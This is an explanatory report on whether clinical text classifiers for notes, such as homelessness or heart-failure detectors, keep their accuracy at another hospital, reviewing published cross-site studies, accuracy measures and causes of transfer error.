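# Does a clinical text classifier's measured accuracy hold at another hospital?

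## What does an accuracy figure from one set of notes measure?

A clinical text classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to the free text of a patient's record, such as homeless or not homeless, or heart failure or no heart failure. Hospitals and researchers use these programs because clinicians write down much that is never entered in the record's coded fields. For example, *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues, 2024) reviewed notes on pregnant patients at Providence, a health system in seven US states, and found 182 patients with current or past housing instability, only 33 of whom had a diagnosis code for it. Housing was also the most studied social circumstance in *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), appearing in 72 of the 142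 studies reviewed.

Developers usually publish a clinical text classifier with an accuracy figure, which they get by running the classifier on notes that people have already labelled. The source hospital is the one that supplied those notes, and the target hospital is the one that wants to use the classifier, often without any labelled notes of its own.

### How the classifiers work

The oldest method is a list of keyword rules. *Using natural language processing to identify the status of homelessness* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. The program first searches a note for the names of three homelessness programmes in Los Angeles County and marks the note positive if it finds any of them. Otherwise, it searches for phrases about housing and marks the note negative if there are none. It then rules out negated phrases, past episodes and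 mentions of somebody else ("my son is living on the street"). Finally, it compares pronouns with the patient's recorded gender, because "he is homeless" in a woman's record probably refers to a relative. The program classifies a patient as positive if at least one of their notes is positive.

Developers build a fine-tuned model without hand-written rules. They start from a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, then adjust its internal weights on labelled notes until its outputs match the labels. The model outputs a score, which is converted to a yes or a no using a chosen threshold. Developers can instead prompt a general-purpose large language model, without adjusting its weights, by giving it the definition of the label, perhaps a few examples, and the note. They still need labelled notes to measure how often the answers are right.

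Newer methods often do better than older ones, but not always. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, compared rules with prompted models on text from Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. When the rules assigned a social category such as housing or employment, they were right 96% of the time, but they found only 68% of the categories present in the text. They had no entry for "Section 8", a US rent subsidy, for example. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, was equally precise and found 84%. But in *Clinical Term Extraction using Open-Source Small Language Models* (2026), a set of keyword patterns detected terms related to the nerve disease ALS better than each of 26 small prompted models.

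### How people make a labelled corpus

Whichever method developers choose, the accuracy figure depends on a labelled corpus. For *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (2020), Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen built one from 4,480 social history sections, the part of a note that covers housing, work and substance use. The sections came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Washington's hospitals. The team wrote labelling guidelines, had four medical students apply them, and revised them after the first round. Two students independently labelled each of the first 300 notes so the team could measure their agreement.

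Few notes mention homelessness, so a random sample wastes much of the annotators' time. The team instead used an algorithm to choose 71% of the training notes for variety and likely usefulness, which raised the share with risk factors such as homelessness. They drew the notes for development (10% of the corpus) and for the final test (20%) at random, to keep the mix close to that of the hospitals' real notes. A held-out test set like this one should not be used to build the classifier.

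The labels that come out of this work are the reference standard, which means they are treated as the truth when accuracy is measured. They are more reliable for some topics than for others. Lybarger and colleagues report a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 to 0.97 for spotting mentions of the five most common topics, including living status. Ralevski and colleagues, whose annotators had to judge whether housing was unstable, report 0.589 before they settled disagreements. Annotators at two different hospitals may disagree even more.

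### A worked example

In this invented example, a source hospital tests a homelessness classifier on 1,000 held-out notes. Reviewers find 200 cases, or notes about a homeless patient, so the prevalence is 20%.

| | Case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these four inner counts.

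| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of cases that the classifier flags | 180 / 200 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | 760 / 800 = 0.95 |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (precision) | share of flagged notes that are cases | 180 / 220 = 0.82 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity | 360 / 420 = 0.86 |
| Accuracy | share of all notes with the right label | 940 / 1,000 = 0.94 |

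Accuracy is the least informative measure here, since a program that flagged nothing would still score 0.80. PPV depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier, so it can change at another hospital even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. F1 also depends on prevalence, and it leaves out the 760 true negatives. Another common measure, the AUC, uses the classifier's scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a random case gets a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

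Published studies often omit the counts behind their accuracy figures. Kersloot, van Putten and colleagues reviewed 77 clinical language-processing studies in *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts* (2020). Of those studies, 88% gave recall and 74% gave F1, but only 16% gave the full table of counts and 8% gave specificity. A reader who has only an F1 of 0.86 cannot work out how many false alarms to expect.

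Each measure also carries uncertainty, because another 1,000 notes would have given slightly different counts. The standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n items is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For sensitivity, n is the 200 cases and not the 1,000 notes:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.90 ± 0.04, or 0.86 to 0.94.

If the source hospital repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the classifier's real sensitivity on that hospital's notes. The formula is unreliable when the measured sensitivity is near 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues report 60 cases found out of 60, for which the formula gives an interval of zero width, while an exact calculation puts the lower limit at about 0.94. The formula also treats every note as independent, although several notes may concern one patient. Wang and colleagues had 226 pieces of text from 171 patients,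 so they calculated their intervals by resampling patients rather than individual pieces of text.

### When the source figure is already too high

Some common practices make the test easier than ordinary use, and a confidence interval does not correct for this. If a patient has notes in both the training set and the test set, a fine-tuned model can learn details of that patient, such as a paragraph that clinicians copy from visit to visit. Those details can raise its test score but will not help it classify notes about new patients. If developers check the test results after each change and keep the version that scores best, the test set has become part of the development data. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, performance usually looks excellent in the development data and much lower in separate data, even from the same population. Kersloot and colleagues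 found no validation on unseen notes in 22 of the 77 studies they reviewed.

It is harder to notice when test notes were hand-picked. Xie and colleagues drew their 100 test patients from those whom an earlier version of the classifier had flagged. Their sensitivity of 100% therefore covers only the homeless patients whom the earlier version had found, and nobody knows how many it missed. Homeless patients also made up 60% of the test set, whereas the finished classifier flagged 0.84% of the 206,993 patients in the full population. Wang and colleagues used keyword rules to choose their test text, and they state that the resulting recall and F1 do not fully reflect performance on ordinary notes. They also checked 500 unfiltered pieces of text, but only 42 contained anything for the classifier to find.

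### What the target hospital needs to know

From here on, the example assumes that the invented source hospital avoided all of these problems and that its figures are sound. The target hospital has 50,000 unlabeled notes, and the classifier flags 3,350 of them, or 6.7%. This flag rate is the only result the hospital can observe without reviewing charts, and it is far below the 22% at the source. The target hospital may have fewer homeless patients, or its staff may describe homelessness in words that the classifier misses, and the flag rate alone is not enough to tell which.

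What the hospital wants is the classifier's expected error over its own notes and their true labels. Write f(x) for the classifier's output on a note x, and y for the label that a correct review at the target hospital would give. The target error is then the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a note drawn at random from the 50,000. Target sensitivity is the probability that f(x) = 1 among the notes with y = 1, and the other measures follow in the same way. The source test estimated something else, the error over the source hospital's notes, at 60 / 1,000 = 0.06. The gap between that estimate and the target error splits into two parts:

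source estimate − target error = (source estimate − source error) + (source error − target error)

The first bracket is sampling error, which arises because the source hospital labelled only 1,000 of its notes. The second is transfer error, which arises because the hospitals differ. The confidence interval covers only sampling error. If the source hospital had labelled 100,000 notes with the same proportions, the interval for sensitivity would be 0.896–0.904 instead of 0.86–0.94, but the transfer error would not change. A very narrow interval can therefore exclude the classifier's sensitivity at the other hospital.

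Transfer error can be by far the larger of the two. In *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers*, a homelessness model trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of Boston hospital records, reached an AUC of 0.97 on test notes from that database but 0.69 on the investigators' own hospital records.

Estimating the likely size of the transfer error requires results from several sites. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect at a new site, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. No single test set could have revealed that spread, though its width may be different for text classifiers. Few developers collect such evidence.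 Of the 77 studies Kersloot and colleagues reviewed, 68 included no test on outside data.

### Three ways in which hospitals can differ

Statisticians sort the causes of transfer error by which part of the relation between notes and labels has changed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of notes changes, but a note with given content keeps the same chance of being a case. Suppose 160 of the 200 source cases contain plain words such as "homeless" or "shelter", and the classifier catches 156 of them. The other 40 contain indirect wording, such as a mention of a patient sleeping on a friend's couch, and it catches 24, for a total of 180 out of 200. At a target hospital where half the cases have indirect wording, the same classifier would have a sensitivity of about 0.79, well below the source interval, even if it performed just as well on each kind of note. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in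 *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance*, state formally that accuracy estimates taken straight from source data are inconsistent for the target under covariate shift, meaning that they approach the wrong value no matter how many source notes are used.

In label shift, only prevalence changes, and clinicians write up cases and non-cases the same way as before. This might happen between two hospitals with the same staff training and note templates if one is next to a large shelter and so sees more cases. Sensitivity and specificity then carry over, but PPV does not because it depends on prevalence.

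When the labelling rule changes, which the machine-learning literature calls concept shift, the same content has a different chance of being a case at the target hospital. Ralevski and colleagues reviewed a note in which the patient "is staying at a motel", and their annotators labelled it as current housing instability. A hospital that counts only people in shelters or on the street as unstably housed would label the same patient as housed. If the classifier flags this note, the same flag is a true positive at one hospital and a false positive at the other.

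Moving a classifier to a new setting rarely fits just one of these descriptions. Before Xie and colleagues revised their rules, they tried the existing version on a new group, seriously ill patients in the same health system. They reviewed 30 of the charts it flagged, and only 60% were correct. They found that clinicians recorded homelessness in somewhat different language for these patients, which suggests a change in the notes. But homelessness may also have been rarer in the new group, which alone would have lowered the PPV, and the 30 flagged charts can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

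## How much has accuracy changed when classifiers moved between hospitals?

To test whether a classifier's accuracy holds elsewhere, researchers run it at a second hospital and compare its output with a reference standard made there. Ideally they leave the classifier unchanged and report the same measure at both hospitals, but many studies do only one of these. The results range from no detectable loss to a classifier that ranked patients worse than chance. Many of the results date from before 2025 and concern keyword rules or small trained models. These methods are now outdated, but the results still show how much a score can change between hospitals.

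### Large losses

Weng, Wagholikar and colleagues (2017), in *Medical subdomain classification of clinical notes*, trained classifiers to recognise a note's specialty, such as cardiology or neurology. They used 431 notes from iDASH, a public data repository, and 91,237 from Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston. The best word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.93 in cross-validation within each collection. When trained on iDASH notes, the classifier gave the right specialty for 73.4% of MGH notes. When trained on MGH notes, it did so for 52.0% of iDASH notes.

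Those two figures reflect more than a change of hospital. The iDASH notes come from a website of transcription samples. Two clinicians read and labelled each iDASH note, whereas a script labelled each MGH note with its author's specialty. The MGH classifier also distinguished 24 specialties and the iDASH classifier only six, so the MGH classifier had more possible wrong answers.

F1 also varied widely between specialties. On MGH notes, the iDASH classifier had an F1 of 0.81 for cardiology but 0.31 for pulmonary disease (down from 0.83 on iDASH notes). It found 69% of the pulmonary notes, but only 20% of its pulmonary labels were correct. By contrast, when the MGH classifier was run on iDASH notes, all of its pulmonary labels were correct, but it found only 9% of the pulmonary notes.

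A higher score on the original notes did not prevent poor accuracy at another hospital either. Weng and colleagues' best neural network had a higher AUC on iDASH notes than the word-based classifier (0.975 against 0.957), but it was right only 24.4% of the time at MGH.

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, fine-tuned Flan-T5, an open language model, to find sentences about six social factors, including housing, employment and social support. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, with rare and common labels weighted equally. The model scored 0.70 on notes from immunotherapy patients in the team's own hospital system and 0.57 on MIMIC-III, the public Boston database.

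Most of that fall came from the housing label, whose F1 dropped from 0.55 to zero. The F1 for relationships went from 0.93 to 0.91, and the F1 for transportation rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The average covers seven labels (the six factors and "none"), so housing alone accounts for 0.08 of the 0.13 lost. Housing was also the rarest label in the training data, with 20 examples. A hospital that wanted to find patients with housing problems would have learned little from the overall score.

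The homelessness model's AUC fell from 0.97 on MIMIC-III to 0.69 at the University of California, San Diego, and its F1 fell further, from 0.92 to 0.07. But 42.3% of the MIMIC-III test notes were cases, compared with 2.5% of the 2,000 notes in San Diego. AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it is the fairer measure of how much the model's performance dropped.

*On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers* also reports that the AUC for domestic violence fell from 0.95 on MIMIC-III to 0.25 in San Diego. At 0.25, the classifier scored a random patient without the label higher than a random patient with it about three times out of four. When the team added invented sentences about each topic to the training notes, the San Diego AUC rose to 0.78 for homelessness and 0.83 for domestic violence. Each San Diego result is based on 50 cases. The MIMIC-III scores may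 also be too high, because the team found candidate notes by searching for set phrases.

### Small and mixed losses

Some classifiers lost much less accuracy, or lost it on one task and kept it on another. In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania and tested them on 100 notes by specialists at the University of Michigan. The models had to decide whether a patient was free of seizures, and to copy out any text that gave the seizure frequency or the date of the last seizure. Agreement with human reviewers was 0.12 lower at Michigan for the decision, but fell only from 0.90 to 0.89 for copying the frequency and from 0.88 to 0.87 for copying the date.

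Two features of the design may have raised the models' measured accuracy at Michigan. The team first adjusted the step that finds the relevant part of a note, because Michigan's notes have a different layout. A neurologist then checked the models' answers instead of labelling the notes beforehand, and a reviewer who has already seen an answer may be more likely to accept it.

The classifier lost more accuracy when it moved within Penn than when it moved to Michigan. Agreement about seizure freedom fell by 0.17 on notes by Penn neurologists who were not epilepsy specialists, and by a further 0.12 on notes by doctors outside neurology. Specialists at the two universities apparently wrote about epilepsy more similarly than doctors in different departments of one hospital did. A target hospital therefore needs to know which clinicians wrote the source notes as well as where they worked.

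A more recent test gave a similarly mixed result. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, 2025) describes a program from New York University (NYU) that grades how well trainee doctors set out the possible diagnoses in their admission notes. It picks out the diagnoses and any words that rank them, then applies fixed rules to give a grade of 0, 1 or 2. On 700 NYU notes, the F1 scores for the three grades were 0.83, 0.78 and 0.75. On 450 notes from the University of Cincinnati, F1 fell to 0.75 and 0.71 for the first two grades and was 0.76 for the third. Here too, each hospital needed its own method of cutting the notes down to the relevant passage.

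For stroke, the measured loss is too small to distinguish from chance. In *StrokeClassifier*, Lee, Schwamm and colleagues (2024) trained a program to sort strokes by cause, using the discharge summaries of about 2,000 patients from Yale New Haven Hospital and MGH. Its accuracy was 0.74 in cross-validation and 0.70 on 406 summaries from MIMIC-III. The standard 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.01. The measured loss was small even though the mix of causes was quite different. Clots from the heart caused 31% of the strokes at the first two hospitals and 51% in MIMIC-III. Training on two hospitals may have helped, but the study had no version trained on a single hospital for comparison.

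The smallest loss was for an asthma algorithm developed at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which uses rules to extract symptoms from children's records and then applies written diagnostic criteria. In *Early Identification of Childhood Asthma*, Seol, Sohn and colleagues (2019) report a PPV of 90% at Mayo and 89% at a hospital in another state with a different record system. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, was 98% at Mayo and 97% at the other hospital. They are reviewing their own group's work and give no patient numbers with these figures, so the result is weaker evidence than the precise percentages suggest. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* reports that in eMERGE, a US research network, adding text processing to patient-finding algorithms generally improved them, both at the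 sites that led development and at the sites that checked them. This is evidence that text processing can still be useful at a new hospital, but it does not show that accuracy stays the same.

### The direction of the move

How well a classifier does at a new hospital can depend on which hospital it was trained at. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) used 1,400 notes each from MGH and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, another Boston hospital. Their classifier uses diagnosis codes, prescriptions and counts of keywords in the notes. On the pooled data it had an AUC of 0.968, compared with 0.964 using the notes alone. When trained at MGH and tested at Beth Israel, it had an AUC of 0.927 (95% interval 0.908 to 0.944). When trained at Beth Israel and tested at MGH, it had an AUC of 0.968 (0.957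 to 0.976), the same as on the pooled data.

The gap may exist because classifiers trained on MGH notes learn less that is useful elsewhere, or because Beth Israel notes are harder to classify, even for a classifier trained on them. Distinguishing between these explanations also requires each classifier's score on notes from the hospital where it was trained.

Ferraro, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability*, collected all four scores for influenza. Teams at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center each wrote rules to extract 70 clinical findings from emergency notes, without seeing the other team's work. The researchers then ran both sets of rules on 200 test notes from each institution.

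| F1 for influenza findings | Utah notes | Pittsburgh notes |
|---|---|---|
| Utah rules | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Pittsburgh rules | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The Pittsburgh rules' F1 fell by 0.03 when they were used in Utah, but they still did as well there as the local rules. The Utah rules' F1 fell by 0.09 in Pittsburgh, which left it 0.12 below that of the local rules. Their precision was no lower in Pittsburgh, but they detected only 53% of the findings there, compared with 71% in Utah.

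The team then used the extracted findings to detect influenza in a year of emergency visits, more than 180,000 in Utah and 230,000 in Pittsburgh. In Pittsburgh, the AUC was 0.95 with the local rules and 0.84 with Utah's. In Utah, the two sets of rules were about equal, at 0.93 and 0.94. The Pittsburgh rules did better than the local ones in Utah on the harder task of separating influenza from similar illnesses, with an AUC of 0.75 versus 0.70. A locally built classifier is therefore not always better, though it is usually the safer choice.

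### Do prompted models lose less?

A prompted model might lose less accuracy at another hospital because developers do not train it on one hospital's labelled notes. The source hospital can still affect the result, since developers often choose the prompt's wording and any examples by trying them on local notes. The published accuracy is also measured on particular notes labelled by particular annotators.

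A direct test would run prompted and fine-tuned models on the same labelled notes at two hospitals and compare how much accuracy each lost. The studies from 2025 and 2026 did only parts of this. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) fine-tuned four language models to make diagnoses and tested them on notes from another institution, where they beat the off-the-shelf versions by 0.16 to 0.19 in accuracy. *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models With Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned models to detect heart disease in children's echocardiogram reports. The best one reached an accuracy of 92.4%, but the gains from fine-tuning did not consistently carry over to 113 patients at Duke University.

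Both studies compare how well models do at the target hospital, not how much accuracy each loses in the move. Suppose a fine-tuned model falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and a prompted one from 0.75 to 0.74. The prompted model loses far less, but the target hospital should still choose the fine-tuned one. The smaller loss would matter mainly to a hospital that has no labels and must rely on the published figure.

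Schaye calls NYUTron and GatorTron "large language models," which can mislead because they are fine-tuned classifiers with 110 million and 345 million weights, tiny by current standards. The Cincinnati team retrained GatorTron on its own notes, so most of GatorTron's scores there do not show how the unchanged classifier performs at a new hospital. Even after retraining, it graded the lists of diagnoses less well than NYU's rule-based program.

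*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of truly prompted models. It tested 46 models on whether each of 29 conditions was present in 180 notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 200 from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston database. The best F1 was 0.725, from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. This score pools the two hospitals, so it doesn't measure the difference between them. Separate scores would also be hard to interpret, because the NIH notes were written at admission and the MIMIC-IV notes at discharge, and a different person labelled each set.

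The accuracy of prompted models can also vary from one set of notes to another. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026), accuracy generally held up across several symptoms and patient groups. But for suicidal ideation, the sensitivity of Llama 3.3 70B was 1.00 on notes about patients with nerve stimulators and 0.80 on another set. As with housing in the Flan-T5 study, a good average hid a drop on the label where a miss could do the most harm.

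Older comparisons do not settle the question either. Guevara and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with GPT-4 only on invented sentences, and the fine-tuned models did better on one task and GPT-4 on the other. The review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (2026) cites work in which a fine-tuned clinical model beat GPT-3, which is several generations out of date. *ClinicRealm* (2026) provides a newer comparison of the two approaches, but only on MIMIC notes.

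There is no good evidence yet that prompted models lose less accuracy than fine-tuned ones. Size may help among fine-tuned models. In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* (2026), larger fine-tuned models generally did better on outside patient messages. The models available in late 2026 are much stronger than most of those in these studies and may well be more accurate at both hospitals. Only new paired tests can show whether the gap between hospitals has also narrowed.

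### Could the models have seen the test notes?

Many of these studies rely on public notes, which raises a problem specific to large language models. A model may score higher on test notes that were in its training data than on new notes from the same hospital. Researchers call this contamination. It makes the transfer loss look too small when the public notes are the target and too large when they are the source.

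The iDASH notes came from an open website, so current models may have been trained on them. MIMIC's notes are less likely to have entered a company's training data, because researchers must sign a data-use agreement to get them, but it is still possible. It is not known whether such contamination has affected any of the scores above.

Mukherjee and colleagues had new labels made for their MIMIC-IV notes, so a model could not have memorised those labels from the database. But its training data could still have included the same notes with their diagnosis codes, which MIMIC also supplies and which overlap with the 29 conditions.

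The cleanest way to avoid contamination is to test on private notes written after the model's training data ends. NYU did this with NYUTron, which was trained on 7.25 million of the hospital's notes dated up to May 2020. The test notes begin in July 2020, so the model cannot have seen them. But it had learned how notes are written at NYU, and Schaye suggests that this helped it outperform GatorTron there. Even without contamination, then, a model's score at the hospital where it was trained may not hold at another.

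### Why there is no standard discount

The measured changes show why it is difficult to estimate a classifier's accuracy at a target hospital by subtracting a typical loss from the published accuracy.

| Classifier | Move | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic violence | MIMIC-III to San Diego | AUC | −0.70 | *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers* |
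| Pulmonary notes | iDASH to MGH | F1 | −0.53 | Weng and colleagues |
| Homelessness | MIMIC-III to San Diego | AUC | −0.28 | *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers* |
| Social factors | Own hospital system to MIMIC-III | Macro-F1 | −0.13 | Guevara and colleagues |
| Seizure freedom | Penn to Michigan | Agreement | −0.12 | Xie, Terman and colleagues |
| Influenza findings | Utah to Pittsburgh | F1 | −0.09 | Ferraro and colleagues |
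| Stroke cause | Yale and MGH to MIMIC-III | Accuracy | −0.04 | Lee and colleagues |
| Heart failure | MGH to Beth Israel | AUC | −0.04 | Sumsion and colleagues |
| Asthma | Mayo to another state | PPV | −0.01 | Seol and colleagues |
| Heart failure | Beth Israel to MGH | AUC | 0.00 | Sumsion and colleagues |

Averaging this column would be meaningless because a loss of 0.1 in AUC is not the same as a loss of 0.1 in F1 or accuracy. Even a loss in the right measure can reflect different errors. The invented homelessness classifier has an F1 of 0.86 at its source hospital, so a loss of 0.13 would leave 0.73. On 1,000 notes with 200 cases, that could mean 68 missed cases instead of 20, with the PPV unchanged, and the hospital would fail to offer help to many homeless patients. It could also mean 113 false alarms instead of 40, with no more missed cases, which would waste social workers' time.

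The size of a loss also depends on the starting score. The Flan-T5 model that scored 0.70 on immunotherapy patients scored 0.65 on radiotherapy patients, the group its training notes came from. Measured from 0.65, its loss on MIMIC-III is 0.08 instead of 0.13. The heart failure changes in the table are measured from the pooled score because there is no separate score for either hospital.

Small test sets add uncertainty. If agreement on seizure freedom was around 0.8, for example, the 95% interval for the 0.12 loss at Michigan runs from about 0.03 to 0.21, so the true loss could be small enough that a hospital might ignore it or large enough to rule the classifier out.

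Changing the reference standard can affect measured accuracy more than changing hospitals. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, tested a social-factor tool in the University of Florida's health system, where they had developed it. The tool had scored an F1 above 0.90 against expert annotations of notes. Against what 414 patients reported in a confidential survey, its average F1 was about 0.10, and it flagged none of the 22 patients who reported unstable housing. Much of the gap probably reflects problems that patients never mentioned or clinicians never wrote down. The survey was also an imperfect standard, since it agreed poorly with a second survey of the same patients. If two hospitals create their reference standards differently, a classifier could appear much less accurate at one of them even if it worked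 equally well at both.

Most of the hospitals in these studies are large American teaching hospitals, and one of them, Beth Israel, supplied notes to six of the studies above, directly or through MIMIC. Little of the evidence comes from small or rural hospitals, or from outside the United States. Gong, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examined records from 40 Chinese hospitals in *Feasibility Assessment of Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Medical Records*, but they measured how fully the records cover social factors and did not move a classifier between hospitals. They could fully extract only seven of the 50 features they looked for, which suggests that those records might contain little that a classifier built on American notes could use.

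The published losses in accuracy may not be typical. Developers ran many of these tests themselves, and a team whose classifier fails at another hospital may fix it before publishing, or not publish at all, which would make the published losses too small. The bias could also run the other way, because a dramatic failure makes an interesting paper, while a hospital that confirms a classifier works has little reason to write it up. Most developers never test on outside data, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

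## Which differences between hospitals cause the errors, and can they be seen in the notes?

Explaining a loss of accuracy requires reading the notes that a classifier got wrong. Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner (2023) did this in *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health*, for a competition in which 15 teams extracted social circumstances from notes at two hospital systems, Beth Israel and the University of Washington (UW). The notes were social history sections that Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen had collected, with those from Beth Israel taken from MIMIC-III.

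For each section, a program had to mark triggers, which are words that signal a topic, such as "lives" for living status. It then had to attach labelled arguments, which are categories such as "current" or "homeless". Microsoft's program, a fine-tuned language model, had the highest F1 in all three rounds.

| Training notes | Test notes | PPV | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 373 from MIMIC-III | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.901 |
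| MIMIC-III | 2,010 from UW | 0.811 | 0.740 | 0.774 |
| MIMIC-III and UW | 518 from UW | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.889 |

F1 fell by 0.127 in the move to UW and rose by 0.115 with local training notes, but these changes partly reflect differences in how hard the three test sets are. The first and third are random samples, whereas the corpus's selection algorithm picked about 69% of the notes in the second. Risk factors are therefore more common in the second set, and the selected notes were harder to classify. On the 259 UW notes in that set that the organisers drew at random, the top three teams together had an F1 only 0.04 lower for triggers and 0.07 lower for labelled arguments than the top three on MIMIC-III.

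That comparison is a little too favourable, because the top three teams changed between rounds. The University of Florida's program came second on MIMIC-III, with an F1 of 0.893, but fell to fourth at UW, with 0.736. The program from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which scored 0.879 on MIMIC-III and 0.766 at UW, replaced it in the top three. A target hospital choosing between the two by their MIMIC-III scores would have chosen the one that did worse at UW.

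On the random UW notes, the largest drop in F1 was for living status, the topic that matters most for a homelessness classifier. Its F1 was 0.14 lower for triggers and 0.17 lower for labelled arguments.

### What the programs misread

Some of the errors on UW notes were false positives. UW clinicians use a template for substance use, and programs trained on MIMIC-III reported substance use even when the template was blank, with nothing after "Tobacco use:" or "Alcohol:". The programs also marked "Lives in a private residence" as a living status. The annotators had left this phrase unlabelled because the labelling guidelines required a living status to show whether the patient lived alone, with family or with others, or was homeless. The phrase does not occur in the MIMIC-III notes, so the programs had no example of it to learn from.

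Programs also missed information when UW clinicians used different terms, such as "toxic habits" for substance use, or "nicotine" where Boston clinicians wrote "tobacco". The MIMIC-III notes usually describe homelessness with the word "homeless", while the UW notes also use "undomiciled", "living on street" and the names of local shelters, such as Union Gospel Mission. Programs missed some of these patients and put others in the wrong category. They also missed people living in nursing facilities or adult family homes, which are rare in the MIMIC-III notes, and jobs described without a word like "works", as in "Cleans carpets for a living."

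Shelter names are a problem for keyword rules in particular. The Kaiser Permanente program searches for the names of three Los Angeles programmes, and that search would find almost nobody in Seattle. A current large language model would probably know that "undomiciled" means homeless and might recognise a well-known shelter. But it could not tell from the note alone that the annotators leave "lives in a private residence" unlabelled, so a developer would have to put that rule in the prompt.

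Patients' circumstances affected accuracy, as did vocabulary. Programs did worse on notes that recorded several facts about one topic, such as a past and a present living situation, or a denial of drug use and a positive drug test. Lybarger and colleagues found that such notes tended to describe more severe needs. A classifier could therefore be less accurate at a hospital whose patients have more severe needs, even if clinicians there write in the same style as those at the source hospital.

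Training on UW notes as well as MIMIC-III removed most of the loss, which suggests that the programs could learn most of these local habits. Some errors remained, including one in a note where the only sign of homelessness was the name "Compass housing", another regional shelter.

### Note types, forms and software

The MIMIC-III notes in the challenge were all discharge summaries. The UW notes came from a pool of about 118,000, of which 83,000 were emergency department notes and only 5,000 were discharge summaries. Moving from MIMIC-III to UW therefore changed the type of note as well as the hospital, and the change in note type may explain some of the loss in accuracy.

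Notes from one hospital can differ a great deal by type. *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (Khambete, Su and colleagues, 2020) used a language model to turn 5,020 randomly chosen MIMIC-III notes into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. When plotted, the embeddings grouped mainly by note type. Ultrasound and respiratory notes each formed a tight cluster, while nursing and physician notes overlapped.

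The data changed in a similar way for the homelessness model that did much worse in San Diego. According to *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers*, the model was tested in Boston on selected sections of discharge summaries. In San Diego, the team used notes from a clinic that assesses patients before surgery, and identified homeless patients through interviews. A patient may have told the interviewer about being homeless even though the clinician's note didn't mention it.

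Record software also changes the text. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* (Fu, Vassilaki and colleagues, 2022) looked at how three institutions record whether patients can dress, bathe and feed themselves. When one institution used GE Centricity software, its clinicians listed the tasks a patient could do alone in a standard sentence. After it switched to Epic, the same information appeared as questions and answers, such as "Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing? No". At a second institution, which used Cerner, physical therapists filled in a form of goals and deadlines. The third institution used almost no templates.

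Fu and colleagues tested standard text-processing tools on these forms. Keyword search alone failed on all of them. A widely used tool for recognising negation failed on the questions and answers, because it works one sentence at a time and the "No" is in a different sentence from "difficulty dressing". The old standard sentence was always in the review of symptoms, but the new questions were nearly always in the social history, so a program that read only one of those sections would lose the information when the software changed. A change of record software can therefore disrupt a classifier already in use as much as a change of hospital can.

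### Copied text, placeholders and old notes

Clinicians write little of the text in a modern record from scratch. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which the note's author had typed only 18% of the text, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. Copying can keep an old fact in the record after it has stopped being true. If a clinician copies "currently homeless" into each new note after the patient has found a flat, a program that classifies patients by their most alarming note will keep flagging that patient. The program's error rate could therefore differ between two hospitals with different copying habits, even if their clinicians used the same words.

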